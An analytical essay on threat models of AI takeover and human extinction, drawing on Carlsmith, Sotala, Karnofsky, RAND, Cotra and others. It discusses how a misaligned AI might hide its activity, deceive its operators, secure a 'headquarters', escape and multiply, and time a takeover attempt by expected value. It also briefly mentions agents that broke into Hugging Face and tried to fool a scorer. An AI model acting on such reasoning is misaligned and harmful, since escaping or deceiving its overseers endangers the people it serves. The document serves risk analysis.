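The first condition is about power, so a system could meet it through hacking and military strategy alone, even if it were hopeless at chemistry. But it has to automate those tasks almost completely, so an assistant that makes human hackers faster would not qualify.

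The second condition excludes a program that writes a business plan on request, because the program doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. But the condition doesn't require a system to have long-term goals or be able to modify itself, and even a system that can only answer questions could count as a planner.

The third condition probably excludes self-driving cars. A self-driving car plans its route, but Carlsmith doubts that it models the world broadly enough to predict what it could do with more computing power, or how people would react if it resisted a shutdown.

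Carlsmith doesn't require AGI. He wants to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power people should take seriously, and he thinks a system could be that dangerous without matching people at everything. For readers who want a more precise threshold, he prefers one at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because his own definition is weaker and also covers some fairly unthreatening systems, he has more to establish in the later steps of his argument.

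### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. In 2021, he estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones were true, so the last column of the table multiplies the probabilities together.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
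| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
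| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Premise 5 requires abilities beyond those in premise 1. The damage a system can do is a poor measure of its power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. That is about sixteen times the trillion dollars of damage premise 4 requires, in one country alone, and a virus can't plan or seize power. An AI system might similarly do enormous damage by disabling banks and ports, but lose any control it had gained once people restored the computers from backups.

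To disempower nearly everyone, the systems must keep what they take while people try to get it back. Premise 1 only requires them to beat the best individual humans at some tasks. Carlsmith accepts that this doesn't mean they could beat the best human organisations, which would have the latest technology, including AI systems that do what people want. He discusses many things that would help a system seize power, such as hiding its activities, acquiring chips and money, and controlling automated factories or human workers. An APS system could be bad at most of them. Some would also take a long time, however clever the system was, since a factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars.

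His 40% for premise 5 therefore includes a forecast about ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the systems become able to defeat a determined human response, and an 80% chance that they do so if they are able. Together these give his 40%. Someone who thought the first chance was only 10% would get 8% for premise 5, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 5% to 1% without any change to the other premises. (The division into 50% and 80% is invented, since Carlsmith gives only the total.)

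He does describe circumstances in which modest abilities might be enough. If nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways, and they already ran most scientific research and drove most economic growth, he thinks people would be in a weak position even if no single system dominated the others. Much of the systems' power would then come from the jobs people had given them.

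People would also have a chance to respond between premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave in ways people notice and correct, which he calls "warning shots". He notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, so a frightening failure could lead to laws that now look politically impossible. But he also points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse. More capable systems might give fewer warnings because they could predict which misbehaviour people would catch. A period without warnings could therefore mean that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had become better at hiding it.

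### Major strategic advantage

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) discusses "crucial capabilities", skills that could lead to a catastrophe and might emerge well before superintelligence. Sotala focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. His shorter post, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the cognitive abilities needed to take over the world. A system with only those abilities would be just as worrying, but people watching for superintelligence might miss it.

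Sotala also considers a less extreme outcome than the complete world domination that Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage would allow. In his definition, an AI has a major strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, meaning serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed both humanity and itself in one attack would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one, because it would not survive to dominate the world.

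The skill an AI needs to gain a major strategic advantage depends on the world's defences, as Sotala illustrates with biological weapons. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario about AI takeover, gives rough numbers for how much those defences might improve. Better indoor air might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects around 15 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences each case would cause fewer than one new case on average, and outbreaks would die out. An AI's ability to design something as contagious as measles would therefore be much less dangerous in that world than it would be today.

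These defences don't yet exist on the necessary scale, and an attacker could look for a pathogen that avoids them. The estimate also assumes that the defences keep working during the attack, but an AI that could hack the warning system might stop them from working.

An AI may also need less skill if people give it a powerful position. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal. A company might put an AI in charge to keep up with its competitors. Or the AI might officially be only an adviser, but if its advice had always been right, no manager would risk their job by ignoring it. In either position, the AI could use the company's resources without first having to escape or steal anything.

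### When an AI would act

In Bostrom's story, the AI waits until it is almost certain to win. Sotala argues that an AI with rivals might act much earlier, even with poor odds, if waiting would make them worse.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it acts now, it has a 5% chance of success, so acting is worth 5. If it lasts until it is fully prepared, it will have an 80% chance. But its developers might replace it before then, or another AI might take over first. The value of waiting is

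(chance of lasting × 80) + (chance of not lasting × value of what it gets anyway)

where the last term covers whatever people give the AI for behaving well. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of lasting | Value of what it gets anyway | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 90% | 0 | 5 | 72 |
| Many rivals | 4% | 0 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Many rivals, but good behaviour pays | 4% | 10 | 5 | 12.8 |

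The AI does better to wait if it has no rivals, but if it has many, it does better to attempt a takeover now, even with only a 5% chance of success. Its abilities are the same in both rows, so no fixed level of capability marks the point at which such an AI would turn against people. If better defences cut the immediate chance of success from 5% to 1%, the AI in the second row would also do better to wait.

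In the third row, the AI waits because it gets something it values from cooperating. AI systems that did most jobs better than people could presumably become rich by selling their work, if the law let them keep the money, and would then have less reason to risk a takeover attempt. But this only helps with an AI that wants something people can provide and believes they will keep their promises.

The calculation assumes that the AI can judge its own chances. An AI that judges them badly might attempt a takeover that has no chance of succeeding. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, so an AI could easily make a similar mistake about a takeover.

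Failed takeover attempts could still be disasters. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems turn on people despite knowing that they will probably lose, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI with a 5% chance of taking over the world might have a much higher chance of killing ten million people. If twenty systems each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people would presumably switch off or restrict similar systems after the first one failed.

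### Several hundred million copies

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can run a great many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) estimates how many copies there could be and argues that they could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. Sotala had earlier suggested in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that if hardware was plentiful when someone discovered the right algorithm, that hardware might run thousands or millions of AIs.

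He imagines that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. His figures are based on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second:

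10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

The computation used to train the model would therefore be enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says "several hundred million", and compares this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions. Karnofsky calls this a "population explosion" in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023).

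Karnofsky illustrates why quantity might be enough by comparing the AI copies to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would find such a population alarming even if it included no geniuses.

The argument does not require superintelligence, but each copy must be able to do everything a remote worker can, including learning a new job, staying reliable for months and noticing its own mistakes. The agents that wrote the two rejected research papers described above could not yet do this. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, because he wants to know whether they could succeed if they tried.

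### The same sum with present-day numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model today with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It has 100 billion active parameters, the learned numbers it uses in producing each token (a word or part of a word), and each copy writes 50 tokens per second. These are round numbers for illustration, not the published details of any model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so one copy needs

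2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10¹³ operations per second

and the training computing could run

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹³ = 5 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.6 million years

That is 1.6 million copies running for a year, about 1/200 of Karnofsky's estimate. His is higher because the model he assumes takes 2,000 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run.

There is a simple reason why larger models don't automatically bring larger populations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token the model learns from. A larger model therefore costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion, and the number of parameters cancels out:

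total running time of all copies = 3 × (tokens in training) ÷ (tokens each copy writes per second)

Training the model on more data increases the number of copies that can run, but only making the model bigger does not. Running 1.6 million copies in the present-day example would therefore require training on about 830 trillion tokens, which is so much data that the estimate may be too high. If the model had 500 billion active parameters and used the same training compute, that compute could run only about 320,000 copies.

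The sum also leaves out several other things, some of which would raise the number:

- Agents read a great deal as well as writing, and chips usually work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains. Both reduce the number of copies.
- Large developers own more chips than they use for a single training run, which increases it. The time that training took matters too. If it took three months, the same chips could run about 6.4 million copies at once.
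- A copy that writes 50 tokens per second produces text more than ten times as fast as a person speaks, and it doesn't sleep. One copy might therefore do the work of several people on tasks it was good at.

None of these adjustments makes the copies more competent, so a million copies of a model that can't manage a long project still can't do the work of a million employees.

At about $1 for 10¹⁷ operations, a rough price for 2021, the training run in Karnofsky's larger estimate would have cost $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing is getting cheaper, but a training run of that size by 2036 would still require a large fall in prices, huge investment, or both.

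Amodei gives a more recent version of the population argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one that other countries take. That is about thirty times the population in the present-day example but far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million, and Amodei makes up for the smaller number with speed and ability. These additions make his version harder to dismiss as a head count, but they also mean it no longer shows that ordinary human ability would be enough.

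### Whether the copies could work together

A large population of AIs is dangerous in this way only if its members cooperate. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could open email accounts and write to one another. One reader of his essay asked what would stop a human overseer from pretending to be an AI and asking about the plans. The AIs would need a way to check one another's intentions, and any reliable method might also let their developers check those intentions.

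This objection is weaker for copies of the same model. Each copy can predict what another would do from what it would do itself, so they might need to communicate very little. But identical copies don't necessarily share a goal. If each copy's goal is a high score on its own task, a million copies have a million different goals and little reason to take risks for one another. To act together, they would have to aim for the same outcome or each expect to gain from joining in. The agents in July 2026 had a common interest, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, but they still often overwrote one another's work.

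Very large numbers of agents would also be hard to coordinate. A company that hired a million people overnight would not know what to do with most of them. Searching a million programs for security flaws is easy to divide among many workers, but designing a weapon is not, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones and someone has to resolve disagreements. AI managers might do this better than human managers, but the July group of about 1,200 agents is weak evidence for what hundreds of millions could do. Much research also has to wait for physical tests, such as year-long drug trials, which don't finish sooner when more scientists read the results.

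### Shared mistakes

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies may help much less than adding people with different training. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in a security system. If the attempts are independent, 300 copies have a 95% chance that at least one finds it. But if the 1% means that the model can always break one system in a hundred and never the other 99, the chance stays at 1% no matter how many copies try.

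Real models fall in between. Their outputs vary, and copies with different instructions or information will try different things. Copies can also share whatever one of them discovers, as the July agents did. But adding copies would not produce an idea that the model can't generate or correct an error that all of them share. Because the copies run the same model, a trick that fools one will probably fool many others, so defenders could study a single copy and use what they learned against the rest.

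Large numbers of AIs can make up for limited ability more easily when most attempts can fail. An AI population could run more scams than any criminal gang, and only a few would need to succeed. Numbers help less with a takeover if the first failure alerts everyone. A thousand average chess players who vote on each move will usually still lose to a grandmaster, and people trying to stop a takeover could also change the rules.

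### Switching the copies off

Hundreds of millions of AI copies would depend on data centres that belong to somebody else, whereas the same number of people would live in many places and could feed themselves. Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. The copies would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely, and he suggests several ways to get one. They might pay people to rent servers for them, or threaten or deceive them into doing it. If AIs already operated military drones, they might defend a site directly or make a deal with a government. Or they might stay on the company's own computers while appearing to do their jobs, which is close to the hidden operation that Cotra described after the Hugging Face break-in.

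A headquarters that could run all 1.6 million copies in the present-day example would need at least 16,000 chips, since a modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, enough for up to 100 copies. That would be hard to hide, because so many chips use as much electricity as a small town. Two thousand chips, the number Sable obtains in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, could run up to 200,000 copies, or 20,000 at a tenth of full efficiency. A hidden group of that size could do a lot of hacking and fraud, but it would have lost most of the numerical advantage the argument depends on.

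A government might also provide the headquarters. If rival countries came to see advanced AI as a military asset, they might put it in guarded sites with independent power supplies, to protect it from spies and missiles. This security would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that the AIs had stopped obeying. The AIs would then need to deceive the people running the site, but they wouldn't need to find or defend one themselves.

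Karnofsky thinks that running fewer copies as a precaution has its own danger. If most of the world's computers were not running advanced AI, a single escaped copy could hack or rent some of them and multiply with little competition. He quotes Carl Shulman's phrase for this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The most important capability here is the first copy's skill at escaping and keeping itself running, which it needs before it can multiply.

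Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover with a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think others will join them. The comparison also weakens his case, because revolutions often fail and governments that fear one usually watch for it. But a government suppressing a revolt normally has soldiers on its side, and people could not assume they would have the same support if AIs did most of the policing and military work.

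### AI systems on the other side

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, but Karnofsky argues that their systems wouldn't keep one another in check if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with each other. He thinks what matters is how the AIs compare with humans in number and resources.

That comparison is right only if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. If 300 million copies are hostile and 900 million do what their owners want, humanity's side has three times as many AIs, as well as the people, the data centres and the police. The population argument therefore lowers the capability threshold but depends on a strong assumption about propensity, that most AI systems are hostile or at least unwilling to help people.

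Karnofsky's scenario depends on many AIs turning hostile. If every company used copies of the same few models, one flaw in training could affect most of the world's AIs at once. Different models trained in similar ways might share it too. But a company would also have a strong interest in making its AIs serve the company, and would probably use other AIs to watch them. When a reader made this point, Karnofsky replied that it assumes powerful ways of controlling AI, which we can't take for granted. He is right, but his scenario requires those methods to fail almost everywhere.

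Carlsmith allows for a more mixed world, in which hostile systems face loyal ones, simpler AI tools and other hostile systems with different goals. The result would depend on how quickly each side noticed what was happening and which side controlled the chips. A small hostile group might still win if the loyal systems were slower or worse at hacking, but its advantage would then come from skill rather than numbers.

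Researchers could test part of the population argument by giving groups of ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand copies of a model the same long project, such as defending a simulated company against skilled human attackers, and measuring how much better the larger groups did. If results stopped improving beyond a thousand copies, several hundred million copies would be much less dangerous than they sound. If results kept improving, a model that looked harmless on its own might be dangerous in large numbers, and developers would need to limit how many copies could work together.

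## Human extinction and the need for physical control

AI systems that defeated humanity would not necessarily kill everyone. People live almost everywhere on Earth, and AI systems now depend on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent losses: a collapse from which civilisation can't recover and a lasting loss of human influence. They point out that anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction must explain why nobody would stop the disaster, survive it or adapt to it. That takes much more than showing that AI could cause severe disruption.

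*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone.

### RAND's hypothesis

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, who proposed the project, says the team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this, but failing to find one would prove much less, since the team's three members examined three kinds of disaster: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

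The team set aside disasters that would kill billions of people but leave survivors, because they wanted to take claims about extinction literally. They also asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the RAND team thinks some people would survive. Humans live in too many places to target, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route, according to a passage of its report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

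The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to spare just one person in two million. He thinks engineered pathogens could probably come close to that death rate among the people they reached, but many communities would cut themselves off. If 1% of the world's population avoided infection, about 80 million people would survive however lethal the disease was. An AI would therefore have to find and kill people who had isolated themselves. The team couldn't determine whether this was likely, but didn't rule it out.

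Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis. It also says that AI's role is unclear, and that whoever made the gases would have to hide a very large chemical industry from international monitoring.

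The findings are therefore less reassuring than Vermeer's summary that it would be "very hard" for AI to cause human extinction. The report also accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. However, each additional method would give the attacker more to control and hide.

### Four requirements for extinction

The team concluded that an AI would need each of four things to cause extinction. Vermeer calls all four "capabilities", but they are of different kinds.

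| Requirement | Kind | Why an attempt would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Propensity | The AI would have no reason to pursue the last survivors |
| Control of key physical systems | Ability and access | Its plans would have no physical effect |
| Persuading people to help, and hiding from them | Ability | People would refuse, or notice and stop it |
| Operating without human maintainers | Ability, plus machines already in place | It would break down as people died, before it had finished |

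The argument for requiring all four is strongest for a pandemic. Such an attack would take many deliberate steps, and the last ones would come after the engineers who keep power stations and data centres running had died or fled. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down by then.

The argument that an AI must be able to survive without people to cause human extinction is weaker for the climate scenario, because greenhouse gases would go on heating the planet for centuries whether or not the AI was still running. The minimum capabilities that The Sociable lists for that scenario don't include surviving without people. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might therefore cause extinction without being able to outlast humanity.

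The objective of causing extinction may not be strictly necessary either. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable uses the Earth as raw material, and people die because they are in the way. The RAND team argues that nobody could release gases on the necessary scale unintentionally, because doing so would require hiding the work from human observers. This is a good argument while people are in charge, but after a takeover an AI might no longer need to hide anything, and its factories could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. It would then need an enormous industry of its own, so the physical requirements are more demanding without the objective.

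### Known technologies and the bombing of Rotterdam

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the RAND study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

This is a fair objection to any claim that the risk is low for every possible AI, because nobody can list the weapons that a superintelligence might invent. But it doesn't show that such weapons are possible. One commenter on the reply asked for a concrete strategy that the study had missed, and another thought the study's critics had changed the standard it had to meet. The study is most informative about AIs that would have to rely on known technology, and it identifies real obstacles for them.

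The Observatory also objects that the study sets the capability threshold too high. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The example shows that control can require only a tiny number of deaths, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities, so it doesn't show that control requires little physical power. The occupation also lasted only five years, until Germany lost the war. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, and would have to keep control against everyone who wanted to take it back.

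If it managed that, extinction would become easier, as the Observatory says. In the comments, a defender of the reply suggests that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as has happened in many genocides. But extinction would eventually leave the AI without even its obedient human helpers. A takeover could therefore remove the need for secrecy and haste, but an AI that wanted to survive would still have to learn to run its own infrastructure.

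### How a system without a body can act

An AI in a data centre can affect the physical world by getting people to do things, by taking over machines that already exist, or by directing robots.

People are by far the most capable of these. They can improvise, repair things and learn a new job from spoken instructions. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the people it needed. It criticises the RAND team for assuming that a pathogen attack would need generally capable robots, although RAND's report, as The Sociable quotes it, allows for human assistance instead. But hired workers can resign, make mistakes or go to the police, and in an extinction attempt they would be among the victims. The persuasion trials described earlier don't show that a model could manage a large group of them in secret.

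Existing machines are less flexible but already numerous. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counts autonomous cars, drones and household robots among the millions of robots in use, and warns that these could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. A hijacked car can block a road and a hijacked drone can follow someone, but neither can replace an electrical transformer. Such machines would therefore be much more useful for disrupting a society than for running one.

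They are most concerned about advanced AI in a robot that can move around easily, handle objects with skill and compute on board. If someone cuts the connection to a distant data centre, a robot that depends on it becomes much less useful, but one with its own computer could carry on. They recommend building robots for specific jobs where possible and banning excessively risky combinations of abilities, though they accept that such restrictions could make an economy less competitive.

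RAND has also tested how officials might respond if AI agents took over physical systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents with unknown goals, which had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

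The players found it hard to choose a response without knowing whom they were fighting. They would have prepared for war if China had launched the attack, but they would have needed China's help to lock down networks if the attackers were rogue AI agents. They also didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Many thought current capabilities would not be sufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

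The exercise is evidence about how well governments are prepared, not about what AI can do, because its designers decided in advance that the agents would succeed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control of it. But the exercise makes it plausible that agents could do serious physical damage with only the robots people had already connected to the internet. Keeping the captured factories supplied and repaired would be much harder.

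### What robots could do in 2026

Robots with general skills have improved quickly but still often fail at simple household jobs. One of the broadest tests is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated two-armed robot attempts 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that came ninth and fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports 45.4% on the public version of the same tasks.

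Results on real robots vary even more. The Shanghai group tested its system on 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 trials of each. *Foresight* (2026), a paper about detecting robots' failures, gives success rates for several robot control programs.

| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 household tasks, Shanghai group | Simulation | 45.4% |
| 100 household tasks, Larchenko and colleagues | Simulation | 27.3% |
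| 12 tabletop tasks, Shanghai group | Real robots | 57.9%, against 26.7% for an earlier model |
| Arranging objects, *Foresight* | Real robot arm | 22% to 65%, depending on the control program |
| Precise Lego task, *Foresight* | Real robot arm | 8% for one control program |

A power station would need a success rate far above 58%. At that rate, a robot would complete a job of ten such tasks, with no second attempts, about 0.4% of the time. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them. The Shanghai group reports testing recovery with a robot that took about four minutes to make pour-over coffee. After the robot failed at one of two steps with the filter, simply trying again worked in 14% of cases at one step and 8% at the other. Adding a component that used the history of the failed attempt raised those rates to 94% and 82%. The result covers only two steps in one task,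 so it doesn't show that robots can recover from unfamiliar breakdowns.

General-purpose AI models are also becoming good at directing robots. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 of the 100 tasks. It scored 0.639 on average, where 1 means every goal is met, compared with 0.108 for their specially trained robot model on the same tasks. The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which it had already done better in trials, and it had practised on other versions of them. However, the Shanghai group reports that Astra also ranked above 40 publicly available robot programs on a separate set of 42 tasks, although it remained limited in precise and fast movements.

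Speed is another problem. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot directed by GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 6.4 minutes per attempt. About 80% of the time in these tests was spent waiting for the model to respond. Faster models would help, but a robot that has to query a remote model before each movement is too slow to catch a falling part.

These results suggest that part of physical competence may be a by-product of better general models. They are much weaker evidence on whether robots can work for years outdoors, in dirt and heat, without people to repair them, because simulated robots don't wear out and the real-world tests were short.

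### Running an economy without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a clearer milestone than AGI. It is a population of AI systems, together with its machines, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Whether AI systems meet this definition depends on their deployment as well as their ability. For example, they might be able to run a power station but have no robots there because people still do the work.

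To stay switched on, the AIs would have to maintain the power grid, the data centres and the robots doing the maintenance. To make new chips, they would have to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with some of the most complicated machines in existence, and replace those machines as they wore out. They would also need buildings, transport and new sources of power, and would have to cope with shortages, pollution and geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks current systems clearly lack these abilities.

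RAND's requirement that an AI operate without human maintainers is easier to meet than Cotra's milestone. An AI that aimed only to outlast the last human survivors might manage for some years on spare chips and parts, without learning to make new ones. Robots would still have to keep the electricity on and repair one another throughout that time.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

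Lee doubts that humanoid robots are dexterous or durable enough yet. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and heal when cut, and a person can work for decades. If 100 million robots each had to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out, the factories would have to handle 5.2 billion repairs a year. Lee also expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, because paying a person to do the rest is cheaper than building a robot that does everything.

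Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do, and the results with Astra give this view some support. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Cotra estimates that factories already make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, the total made would reach about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after roughly 13 and a billion after 17. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a good enough prototype already exists and how many robots would be enough, more than about how fast factories can expand.

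They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know the quirks of a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could rediscover the rest by trial and error. The financial argument is plausible for chip factories, where demand is high and faster expansion would be worth a great deal, but less convincing for the thousands of minor suppliers they depend on, where automation would save little money.

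Cotra mentions one route that avoids most of these problems. Very intelligent systems might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials, much as bacteria do. Lee accepts that AI might eventually develop such machines but thinks it could take decades. A threshold based on this route would have to specify a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made, so progress in ordinary robotics is weak evidence of how close that threshold is.

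### Why an AI might keep people alive

An AI could take over without being self-sufficient. If it controlled governments, it could leave people working in mines and power stations, just as human rulers rely on others to grow their food. Lee thinks AI systems could in principle run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He hopes nobody would put up with this, and getting people to obey would be the hard part. An AI would therefore need more skill at managing people to take over than to cause extinction, which instead requires machines that can do people's work.

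This dependence gives an AI that wants to keep running a reason to keep people alive, whether or not it cares about them. Cotra writes that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. For the same reason, an AI planning a takeover might avoid weapons that would wreck the power grid or kill the engineers.

The protection covers only the people the AI needs. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Forty million would be about 0.5% of the world's population. The true number is probably larger, since those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, but it may still be far below eight billion. An AI with good reason to avoid human extinction could therefore still have little reason to avoid a catastrophe that killed most people.

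The number of human workers an AI would need will also fall as companies automate more of the work. Cotra points out that this matters for takeover as well as extinction, because an AI that needed millions of willing workers would be vulnerable to a general strike, but one that needed only a thousand could perhaps bribe or threaten them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues add that if robots take over repair work, there may be few trained people left to restore services after an attack. Automation could therefore give an AI less reason to keep people alive and also make people less able to manage without it.

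An AI would also have to judge correctly how much it depended on people. If it underestimated how much unwritten knowledge its power stations relied on, it might kill the people who had that knowledge and break down months later.

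## Loss of human influence without a takeover

Dependence on human workers restrains human rulers as well as AI systems. A government has to keep enough taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to cooperate, and a company has to attract staff and customers. If AI replaced people in these roles, people could lose the influence the roles give them, even if no AI system had a hidden goal or a plan of its own. They might lose it gradually, as companies and governments replaced staff for ordinary reasons, or suddenly, if a small group used obedient AI to seize power.

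### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also need human labour and thought to function, which limits how far they can drift from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

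In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex work. AI might take over the complex work too, and the income from it would then go mainly to whoever owned the AI.

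States need people to pay taxes, provide security and apply the law. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue have less reason, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to resemble them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials and judges use discretion when applying rules. AI systems in those jobs might do neither, and they could also make protests much easier to predict and prevent.

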